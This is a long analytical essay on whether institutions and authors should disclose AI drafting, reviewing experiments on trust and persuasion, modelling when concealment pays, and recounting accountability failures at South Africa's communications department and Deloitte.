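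Whether an author keeps more trust by disclosing AI use or by staying quiet depends on the chance of getting caught. If exposure reduces trust one and a half times as much as disclosure does (a ratio chosen only for illustration), an author who cares only about trust does better by staying quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. For a short official letter that AI drafted and someone edited, the chance is probably far lower, because detectors do badly on such texts. The greater loss of trust from exposure is therefore a good reason to disclose only where exposure is likely or the author has other reasons to be honest.

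### Why an admission costs trust

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is desirable, appropriate or acceptable in its setting. People expect human effort in writing, thinking and creative work. An author who discloses using AI for some of that work seems to break this norm, which makes people wary. An author who uses AI without disclosing it still appears to be working in the usual way.

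Algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine's output less than a person's, does not seem to fully explain why disclosing AI use lowers trust. In the experiments, disclosure lowered trust beyond any such aversion, even when participants already knew that AI was involved. Disclosure itself apparently draws attention to the use of AI and leads people to ask whether it was proper.

Later work on the same explanation, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into parts. The researchers first asked people to write about their reactions to AI use and analysed the answers, then ran an experiment with short invented scenarios and repeated it. They found that disclosure lowered three perceptions on the way to lowering trust:

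- Typicality, roughly whether this is how people normally do the job.
- Commitment, or how much the author seems to have invested in the work.
- Authenticity, or whether the work seems genuinely the author's own.

The researchers propose that these perceptions decline in that order, each affecting the next. The order is harder to establish than the declines, because they all occur within minutes of the same disclosure.

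If this account is right, the penalty should vary a lot between official texts. People don't expect a tax office to write each reminder by hand, so AI drafting would hardly seem unusual there. The penalty should be larger for a mayor's letter to the family of a firefighter who died on duty, because its value to the family lies mostly in the mayor having taken the trouble to write it.

An AI label does not always reduce trust, even trust in the author. In an experiment in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, participants in a game received one message from another player, who had disclosed using AI, disclosed not using it, or disclosed nothing. Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups on either an objective or a subjective measure. For subjective trust, the data were 37 times more likely if the groups were the same than if they differed. For objective trust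 the ratio was only four, so a small effect remains possible. The norm that a professor seems to break by using AI for grading also may not apply to a message between players, which is not professional work.

### Persuasion and belief

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, studied whether a label makes an argument less convincing. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies that few people had strong views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They had corrected its factual errors by hand. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

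The messages shifted views by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label is therefore unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than 1.73 points, or about 18%. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those given an AI or human label, 92% believed it, so they had not simply disregarded it.

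Older participants were the one exception among the groups the researchers examined. They responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human expert label. That could matter to a pensions office, but the comparison is with a credited expert, and most official letters do not credit anyone.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on a text closer to ordinary public information. Their 3,861 participants came from a British panel recruited from randomly selected addresses, so they represented the public much better than the usual online volunteers. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial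 intelligence."

The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy by 3.2% of the range. Support for the policy fell by only 0.022 points, well within chance, and concern about online misinformation in general also barely changed.

### How all three results can hold

| Study | What the notice told people | What people judged | Result |
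|---|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann | A person or organisation had used AI for its work | The person or organisation | Less trust |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model had generated the message | The policy, before and after reading | Same persuasion |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT had generated the article | The article and the policy | Slightly less belief and interest, same support |

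Readers can judge an argument largely from the text itself. The point that colleges earn large sums from unpaid athletes is equally good whether a person or a model wrote it. Support for a policy like basic income also rests partly on long-held political views, which a one-line AI label under an article is unlikely to change. A student, however, cannot inspect a professor's judgement from the text in the same way and has to trust that the professor used some. Disclosing AI use gives the student a reason to doubt that.

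Wang and colleagues found that an AI label made a text seem less accurate, while Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect. The word "expert" in Gallegos and colleagues' label may have reassured readers in a way that "ChatGPT" in Wang and colleagues' label did not. Gallegos and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, who tend to be familiar with AI, whereas 53% of the British sample in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were not sure.

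Another result from Britain makes familiarity a plausible explanation. Before the article, half the participants read a short neutral text about generative AI and its growing use in news. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller in that group. Combined with the average effect, this implies a reduction of roughly 0.24 points for participants who had not read the text and 0.08 for those who had. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that drawing attention to AI would make readers more suspicious. The result is hard to reconcile with the finding that familiarity made no difference to trust in the person, unless familiarity makes readers more likely to accept the text but not to approve of whoever used AI to write it.

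*Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2024) found the same pattern in news. Americans who read real AI-generated articles trusted the labelled ones less, even though they did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. They may have had a clearer idea of what journalists are supposed to do, which would fit the legitimacy explanation. Listing an article's sources largely removed the loss of trust. A ministry could cheaply do the same, which would also help readers check the facts.

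An AI label can also lower readers' opinion of the author without lowering their opinion of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Rae in which people trusted the quality of a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought the labelled creator was less qualified and had made less effort.

Warnings about chatbots can also change people's opinions more than they reduce the chatbots' influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers labelled a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A basic notice that the system was AI changed nothing they measured. Explicit warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Official disclaimers may work no better. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated advisory paragraphs with various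 disclaimers. Their trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high whichever disclaimer they saw. People who notice the disclaimer on an automatic Spanish translation of a storm warning might rely on the translation anyway.

Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism and found no consistent penalty. Only ten of the studies concerned disclosure. Five of these gave a usable result for credibility (two null, two mixed, one positive) and three gave one for trust (two null, one mixed). Licenji and Hoxha propose that an AI cue can prompt two separate judgements, whether the information is right and whether this is a proper way to produce news. That distinction fits the evidence well, but the counts deserve less weight because the ten studies include none of the four that the review's introduction cites as evidence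 of a disclosure penalty.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

A label can inform people only if they interpret it correctly. The classic evidence on this is now somewhat old. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments run in 2023 and 2024 with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. The AI headlines came from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5.

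In the first experiment, people rated either how accurate 16 news headlines were or how willing they would be to share them. The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. It lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, including human-written ones that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. Without labels, readers rated the AI headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals on a six-point scale. Labelling them removed 0.21 points, nearly all of that advantage.

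The second experiment showed why. Some participants learned beforehand what "AI-generated" meant, and the researchers varied the definition:

| Definition | Effect of the label compared with no label |
|---|---|
| None given | Lower ratings |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
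| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Lower ratings |

People who saw an AI label without a definition reacted almost exactly like those who thought that AI had done everything. The European Union's basic "AI" icon, which comes without a definition, may therefore suggest more automation than occurred. Neither experiment supported the earlier fear that readers would treat unlabelled headlines as more accurate because others nearby had labels.

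Altay and Gilardi's definitions removed the penalty, but Schilke and Reimann's gentler wordings did not, perhaps also because the studies measured different outcomes. A reader who learns that AI only polished a headline has no reason to doubt its facts, but might still think that a professional should polish their own work. In a preregistered experiment with 547 participants, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty", relative to human-written text, both for text that AI had wholly created and for text that it had helped to write. Changing "AI-generated" to "AI-assisted" may therefore do little to protect an author's reputation.

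A longer notice can explain more but takes longer to read. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. A one-line notice stated that the article "was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The detailed notices listed the steps where AI had helped, stated that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. These detailed notices are close to the disclosure by function that would suit official text.

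| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Share willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust scores fell significantly only with detailed notices on lifestyle news. Yet 22 of the 34 participants in the analysis preferred the detailed version, and many of those who liked the short one wanted to be able to click for more. Source checks increased with both kinds of notice, but in interviews people mostly said they had looked up sources out of interest in the topic, and only four mentioned AI as a reason.

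This is weak evidence. The researchers recruited only 40 people, around one research institute, and most of those they analysed were aged 25 to 34. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so later changes could partly reflect practice or boredom. The detailed notices also differed from the short ones in several ways, so we can't tell whether the length, the account of AI's role or the promise of human review made the difference. Six of the 40 did not notice or read the notice in at least one session, even though the researchers had told them to read it, so people opening a council letter at home would probably miss notices more often.

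### Labels on true and false science posts

In an online experiment in China in spring 2024, an AI label made people more doubtful of true text than of false text, the reverse of what a useful label would do. The 433 participants left after data checks each rated the credibility of eight short popular-science posts about food safety and disease. GPT-4 had written all eight, four of them accurate and four based on rumours that fact-checkers had debunked. Posts appeared at random either without a label or with a red warning at the top that the content had tested as AI-generated.

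The AI label lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones. Participants with negative attitudes to AI marked down the true posts more than others did. On one of the two topics, they also showed a smaller increase in how credible they found the false posts. The researchers suggest that readers see machines as objective, which makes false claims more believable, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes sound explanations less believable.

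Another possible explanation is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement, without anyone thinking that AI is objective. The researchers had chosen true posts that a test group found credible (above 3.5 out of 5) and false posts that it did not (between 1.5 and 2.5), so this uncertainty would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle. The data cannot easily separate these explanations. Either would be bad for public information, because readers would become worse at telling accurate posts from inaccurate ones.

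The result for the Chinese posts is unusual, since Altay and Gilardi found that a label lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. The posts also had no author or institution attached, and the red warning looked more like an accusation from a detector than a voluntary disclosure. A measured notice from a health ministry under its own name might work differently. Until someone repeats the experiment with such notices, the result is a reason to test a label on both accurate and inaccurate text before adopting it.

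### Whether the penalty will fade

Nearly all these experiments measured people's reactions to a scenario or a few short texts in one sitting. Someone who gets a dozen official letters a year with the same notice may stop noticing it, or may learn from experience that the letters are reliable. Participants usually had nothing at stake, whereas a claimant might read every word of a letter about housing benefit. Gallegos and colleagues caution that their messages lacked the institutional affiliation of real communications. Experiments in which the author is a public body or a company leader also involve trust in the institution itself.

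The samples are also narrow. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure experiments it cites, including Schilke and Reimann's, used only American, Dutch and British participants. *Man vs. machine* is an exception. It covered eleven countries and found that readers did not distrust AI-generated text on a research blog when they learned that AI had written it.

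Schilke and Reimann think the penalty may shrink as AI becomes more common and reliable, and some recent results point that way. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 people who read texts marked as AI-produced rated the texts' trustworthiness at 5.21 on average, against 5.38 among 391 people who saw no source. The difference was not statistically significant, nor were the differences in interest, understanding, intention to act or willingness to share. But the texts and measures differ from those of older studies, so a smaller effect does not prove that people's attitudes have changed. To show that, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment every year or two on comparable samples.

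A smaller penalty also need not mean that people have come to trust AI. A label's effect depends on what readers assume when there is none. Among participants who saw no label in the 2024 persuasion experiment, 39% thought that a person had written the message, 31% thought that AI had, and the rest were unsure. Suppose readers trust a text that they know to be AI-written *P* points less than one that they know to be human-written, and put the chance that an unlabelled text is AI-written at *q*. A label then lowers trust by

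*P* × (1 − *q*)

If readers trust a text 10 points less when they know AI wrote it, and they think an unlabelled text has a 30% chance of being AI-written, an AI label lowers their trust by 7 points. If AI writing becomes so common that they put the chance at 80%, the label lowers trust by only 2 points, although they dislike AI text as much as before. The label has less effect because they now trust all unlabelled text 5 points less, including text that a person wrote with great care.

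## Disclosure, discovery and trust in the institution itself

A fall in trust caused by an AI label is harmful only if people had good reason to trust the text or its author, though researchers who test these labels mostly treat it as harmful. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a quality of the person or organisation relied on. In her view, the aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting those who are competent, honest and reliable and being wary of those who are not. Similarly, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* says trust in AI should be "calibrated", or matched to what AI can reliably do.

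Suppose 90% of one ministry's letters are correct and 60% of another's are, but the public expects 85% from both. People underrate the more accurate ministry by 5 points and overrate the less accurate one by 25, an average error of 15 points. If both ministries add the same AI label and the public then expects 75% from each, people underrate the first by 15 points and overrate the second by 15, so the average error is unchanged. The label would help if it lowered trust mainly in the less accurate ministry.

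Most people can't check an official letter themselves, so they rely on their opinion of the institution that sent it. An AI label might reduce trust in the letter but not the institution, or in the institution but not the letter.

### AI labels and late revelations at a health agency

The most direct test used Instagram posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 American adults four real CDC posts about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four.

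The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One saw the posts without any mention of AI, and another saw them with a badge and caption denying that the CDC had used it. A third group saw a badge and caption saying that AI had generated the posts, and a fourth saw a badge and caption saying that AI had edited them. The last group saw the posts without any label, then a message about recent news reports that the CDC had been using generative AI to make posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

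The AI label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and people who saw it learned less. The paper describes this as 17% less information retained, but the 17% is a drop in the odds of a correct answer. Participants averaged 6.3 correct answers out of eight, so the drop amounts to two or three percentage points, or about a fifth of a question per person. The badge itself does not seem to have distracted people, because those who saw the "no AI" badge learned as much as those who saw no badge.

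Trust in the CDC, by contrast, averaged about 5.6 out of 7 among people who saw no AI label, and the label changed it by only 0.01. It was 0.51 points lower among people who learned of the AI use afterwards, and they also thought the CDC less transparent than people who had seen a label did. The paper's first test of trust in the CDC combined everyone who learned of the AI use at any stage and gave an average loss of 0.18, but nearly all of that loss came from the group that found out late. A communications office that saw only the average could easily conclude, wrongly, that labels had damaged the agency's reputation.

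Under O'Neill's distinction, people who believed the posts less because of the label were worse off, since the posts were accurate and professionally made. The fall in trust after the revelation is much easier to justify because, according to the message, the CDC had chosen to conceal something, and honesty is part of what makes an agency trustworthy.

The size of that fall is less certain than its direction. Participants rated the CDC right after reading the accusation, and the experiment did not test whether their opinion later recovered. The message also combined AI use with deliberate concealment, so an agency that had only forgotten a label might see a smaller fall. But *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) found the same pattern in an experiment with 997 participants. Crediting AI in the byline had no significant effect on credibility, whereas later revealing concealed AI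 use lowered the credibility of both the article and its source.

The wording of the label made no clear difference. Posts labelled as "edited" by AI lost 0.20 points of credibility and those labelled as "generated" by AI lost 0.16, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An agency that wants credit for using AI only lightly will probably have to explain what it did, which is hard to fit in a social media post.

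### What the institution's name adds

The more trusted an institution is, the more credibility its name can add to a text. In a German online experiment, 1,029 people read the same argument for flu vaccination, written by medical experts. The researchers credited it to ChatGPT, to STIKO (Germany's standing committee on vaccination), to STIKO with ChatGPT, or to nobody.

People rated the argument 0.40 points stronger on a five-point scale under STIKO's name than under ChatGPT's. Adding ChatGPT to STIKO's name lowered the rating by 0.25 points, well over half of that advantage, and the argument was not rated significantly higher under both names than under ChatGPT's alone. The gap between STIKO and ChatGPT was widest among people who trusted STIKO most, while trust in AI made no difference.

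The participants were unusually well educated, and about half had never used a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers excluded 130 people who could not name the source they had seen, so the effect would be smaller on people who skim a leaflet. Participants rated the argument, and the experiment did not measure whether they thought less of STIKO afterwards.

### Replies to citizens who do not know

AI can make official replies more popular when its use is not disclosed. For *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2026) took 20 exchanges from the Local Leaders Message Board, a Chinese website where people write to local officials and receive formal answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite both sides of each exchange to be clearer and more polite.

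Each of 220 citizens then rated six official replies, three original and three rewritten, without knowing that AI had changed any of them. On five-point scales, the rewritten replies scored 0.34 points higher for politeness, 0.28 for satisfaction and 0.27 for how much they increased trust in government. Clarity improved by only 0.10. A separate group of 214 civil servants, also unaware of the AI, rated the citizens' messages and found the rewritten ones more polite, more respectful and somewhat easier to answer.

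The gain in trust is a problem for anyone who wants trust to be well placed, because the local governments had not repaired more roads or handled more complaints. The replies were mostly nicer and only slightly clearer. The researchers also told the model to offer reassurance where appropriate, by outlining the steps being taken or setting clear expectations. A model that does this in a real office could describe steps that nobody has planned, and the citizen would trust the government more because of them.

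Zhang and Nie point out that people might react differently if they knew about the AI. The citizens they studied were also mostly young, urban graduates, and people elsewhere may expect a less formal tone from officials.

American legislators have a similar problem with volume, since each member of the House of Representatives represents about 747,000 people. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes two experiments by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University, who asked people how far they could trust a legislator after reading replies to a constituent's query. The replies were boilerplate, written by a person with AI's help, or written by AI with or without close human oversight. The boilerplate did badly, and the AI-assisted replies earned more trust, especially where a person had been involved.

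Boilerplate is the right comparison for many offices, because a busy legislator is unlikely to send each constituent a thoughtful personal letter. But a constituent who gets a personal letter probably takes it as a sign that someone considered their view. The GovLab also notes that better replies may change what people think of politicians without changing how politicians respond to their concerns. The researchers told some participants when AI had drafted a reply. A summary of Kreps's work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concludes that disclosure and human accountability matter for such communication.

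An institution can also raise or lower trust by what it emphasises about its AI use. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions, made with or without AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. When the descriptions made clear that AI decisions could be hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment was about decisions, not drafting, but a ministry writing an institution-wide statement faces the same temptation to stress efficiency, because a page about time saved would probably earn more trust than one that also explained how to contest a letter.

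### Chief executives and managers

Employees know their chief executive's style better than citizens know a ministry's, but they are not much better at spotting AI. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) trained an AI system on a chief executive's past communications and asked the firm's employees to tell its answers from the executive's own. The employees were right 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

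Employees rated answers less helpful when they believed AI had written them, whether or not it had. A second experiment used a general audience and public statements by several chief executives, and an AI label had the same effect whether or not it was true. Readers can therefore rate a chief executive's own writing as less helpful if it sounds like a chatbot's.

Managers' emails are more personal, and using AI to write them appears to do the sender more damage. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about emails written with low, medium or high levels of AI help, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*. Respondents found the AI-assisted emails professional, but managers who used more than a little help risked seeming less trustworthy. ScienceBlog reported that the emails offered congratulations and that only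 40% to 52% of employees saw supervisors as sincere when AI had helped a lot. Employees also doubted these managers' integrity and ability to lead, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2025).

A congratulatory email is close to the worst case, for the same reason that a mayor's letter of condolence is. A routine notice would probably reduce trust in the manager much less.

Leaders seem to expect this. In four studies with 2,507 participants, *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) found that leaders were reluctant to let an AI assistant deal with employees on their behalf, mainly because they thought it would fail to show that they cared. They were more willing to use a human assistant, and least willing to use AI for sensitive matters. The assistants in these studies talked to employees directly. Leaders who only want help with a draft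 may be less reluctant, since employees are less likely to notice.

### Investors

Investors, by contrast, care less about sincerity and more about what a text reveals. The evidence comes from published company documents, so it shows what happened alongside AI writing but not whether AI caused it.

Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of US company reports. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's launch, and the more AI had contributed to these sections, the less investors seemed to learn from them. This did not depend on investors seeing an AI label. One explanation is that models replace specific concerns with general language that could apply to any firm. But companies with little to report may also be more likely to leave the drafting to AI.

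AI drafting is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty. *More Than Human*, a study of companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive in tone but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used it less. An investor might therefore reasonably trust an AI-drafted report to be honest and still complain that it contained little useful information.

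### When hiding is cheaper

An institution that uses AI can disclose it or stay silent and hope that nobody finds out. If disclosure costs *d* in trust, exposure costs *e*, and the probability of exposure is *p*, silence costs *p* × *e* on average. Hiding is cheaper whenever

*p* < *d* / *e*

This threshold was two-thirds in the earlier illustration for individual authors. The thresholds from the CDC experiment are much lower, and they depend on what the agency counts as a loss from disclosing.

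| Cost of disclosing | *d* | *e* | Hiding is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the CDC, best estimate | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% |
| Trust in the CDC, top of the margin of error | 0.17 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Credibility of the post | 0.18 | 0.51 | 35% |

An agency that cares only about its reputation should disclose its use of AI unless it is almost certain that nobody will find out. A campaign manager who needs people to believe this month's posts has a stronger reason to hide it. The last row is rough because it counts a point of credibility for a post as equal to a point of trust in the agency.

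These thresholds also apply only if everyone hears about the exposure, as they did in the experiment. A label reaches people as they read the post, while a newspaper story about the CDC might reach one reader in ten. The average loss per reader would then be about 0.05, and the thresholds would be ten times higher. The first would rise to about 20%. The other two would exceed 100%, so hiding AI authorship would cause a smaller average loss than disclosing it even if exposure were certain.

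The risk of exposure also grows with each unlabelled text. Suppose each one has a one in 1,000 chance of being exposed as AI-written, independently of the others, and a single case is enough to discredit the institution. After 431 texts, the chance that at least one has been exposed passes 35%. A small charity that sends two appeals a year might never publish that many, but a national ministry could do so within months.

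For some texts, disclosure removes the benefit of using AI. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that fundraising letters increased donations by similar amounts whether AI or people had written them. The increase disappeared when the letters disclosed AI involvement, even if a person had written the letter and AI had only edited it. A charity would therefore raise more by writing its own letters than by using AI and disclosing it, but it would raise about as much by using AI without disclosing it. Long and colleagues similarly suggest that health agencies avoid AI in their messages unless its other benefits make up for the loss of credibility.

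### What changes the chance of discovery

Readers are unlikely to discover AI use on their own. Participants in the CDC experiment, where no AI was used, did not suspect it when nobody mentioned it, and employees in the Wade test did little better than chance at recognizing it.

Detection software raises *p*, particularly for institutions that publish a lot, because it can reveal a pattern across hundreds of texts despite its errors on single short ones. In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons ran two commercial detectors on companies' earnings calls. After GPT-4's release in early 2023, AI-like text increased in managers' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions. The comparison is persuasive because the same managers spoke in both parts of the call.

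Published text also stays available, so a ministry deciding whether to label a report today has to consider the detectors of 2030 as well as current ones. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff said they use AI, so a researcher with a better detector would have plenty of text to check.

Public bodies face a further risk that most companies do not, because anyone can request their records. The GovChat researchers obtained their chatbot logs this way. One request can expose years of undisclosed use at once, so the chances of discovery for separate texts are not really independent, although the calculation above assumed they were. A leak can also expose many texts at once. Everyone who prompted the model, edited the draft or approved it knows that AI was used, and some of them will eventually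 leave on bad terms.

The institution controls part of this risk. An office can delete its drafts and logs without lying, and it then has less to release. Axon's original decision not to save first drafts of police reports had this effect. Rules that require agencies to keep drafts, like California's for police reports, therefore make disclosure more attractive and errors easier to trace.

If exposure also brings a fine that hurts the institution as much as losing *f* in trust, hiding does less expected damage than disclosing only when *p* is below *d* / (*e* + *f*). With illustrative values of 2 for *d* and 5 for *e*, the threshold is 40% without a fine and 10% with a fine equivalent to 15. In the EU, though, no fine applies to a properly reviewed text without a label. Its readers may still feel deceived if they find out, so a ministry that complies with the law can still incur the exposure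 penalty.

### The institution's choice and the public's

The calculation includes only the institution's losses. A claimant who receives a letter containing an invented rule benefits from a label that prompts them to check it, but neither *d* nor *e* includes that benefit. When a careless ministry is exposed, the calculation treats the lost trust as harm to the ministry, though the public may be better off trusting it less. A ministry that successfully hides its use of AI keeps trust it may not deserve.

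The person who decides whether to disclose AI use may not face the consequences. A minister who doesn't mention the use of AI in a press release gets the better headline now, but a successor may have to answer for the omission four years later. Other institutions can also suffer if one agency's undisclosed use is exposed and people become suspicious of every unlabelled letter.

The two interests can also diverge in the opposite direction. In the CDC experiment, an up-front label protected the agency's reputation, but people believed accurate health posts less and learned slightly less from them. A cautious agency might therefore label everything, even melanoma advice that two doctors had checked line by line, because the harm is to its readers. If the advice is correct, the public would be better served by whatever helps people take it in, provided they can find out in some other way how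 the agency uses AI.

*The AI Transparency Trap*, an article on the website of Van Buren County, Michigan, takes Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments as a warning about the county's own bulletins, using a notice about a recycling programme as its example. Its advice is "Normalize, Don't Just Disclose". The county wants to explain why it uses AI, and when it does not, as part of a wider conversation about modernising its services rather than in a footnote under the contact number. It would also rely on results such as faster pothole repairs to show the benefits.

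This could make disclosure more attractive. The exposure penalty is partly a reaction to AI use and partly a reaction to concealment. If *d* is 2 and concealment adds 3, the threshold is 2/5, or 40%. If residents come to see AI drafting as normal and *d* falls to 1, the threshold becomes 1/4, or 25%, because concealment still adds 3. A weakness of the advice is that residents could get used to AI whether or not the county checks its drafts. Faster pothole repairs are good evidence about the roads department but weak evidence about whether a letter on property tax is correct.

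The county's AI policy, adopted in March 2025, still requires staff to label AI output clearly in public-facing contexts, keep logs and report incidents, and it holds them responsible for the content. The article has no such label. It ends with the question of whether AI helped to write it, and the answer "uhm, maybe."

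## Accountability when an official text goes wrong

Van Buren County's policy holds staff responsible for the AI output they use, but that matters only if somebody can make them answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

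The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain a failure in front of television cameras. But Bovens says some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only giving out information. He also does not count transparency as accountability, because published information can help a forum but doesn't oblige anyone to examine it.

If a benefits letter cites a nonexistent rule, an AI label might prompt the claimant to look the rule up. The claimant still needs a way to question the ministry, someone with the power to rule against it, and a remedy such as back payment. Appeal procedures and courts provide these whether or not the letter is labeled.

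Official texts also pass through so many people that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member, or each person for their own part. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it works only if the forum can find out who did what. A language model adds another contributor, one that a parliament cannot summon to a hearing.

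### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published an 86-page draft national policy on AI, which the Cabinet had approved, and invited comments. Two weeks later the civil rights group Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. The next day the news outlet News24 reported that at least six of its 67 references were fictitious. The department initially said this did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider.

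Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement reported in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without verification. He promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

Nobody had disclosed any use of AI to the public or within the department. Malatsi later told members of parliament that the department learned of the false citations from the press, iAfrica reported. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes the hearing on 26 May. The department had suspended two officials, who then acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but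 would not confirm that the false ones came from it.

The committee kept asking how two people could be responsible for a failure in a document that had gone through drafting, review and approval. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He appointed seven unpaid outside experts to examine the next draft, though the department will still write it. ITWeb reported that the committee remained unsatisfied with the department's account.

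So far this is accountability much as Bovens describes it, with explanations, hard questions and consequences. It has since weakened. Whitehead (2026) reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* that the department planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but by September that had slipped to March. In November the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), which leaves parliament little use for its right to ask questions.

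### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers on benefits who do not meet their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

On 22 August a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about sources cited by Deloitte that did not seem to exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). Emails the department later released show the journalist knew that Deloitte had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six different pages, and that Crawford had confirmed neither existed. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked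 Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day.

The department knew that Deloitte was using AI and had agreed that a tool based on ChatGPT could help analyse computer code. But in a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte said its staff had also used AI just before delivering the report, to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

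Deloitte also claimed in that letter that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had "at no point" told the department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct the record and return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its own policy on telling clients about AI.

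Deloitte returned more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. Bhattacharya's survey for Rest of World gives the refund as $290,000, roughly the value of the whole contract in US dollars. In an October letter, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and took responsibility because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter (Deloitte, 2025) does not mention AI, and it fits poorly with the firm's statement six weeks earlier that staff had reviewed the output in line with policy.

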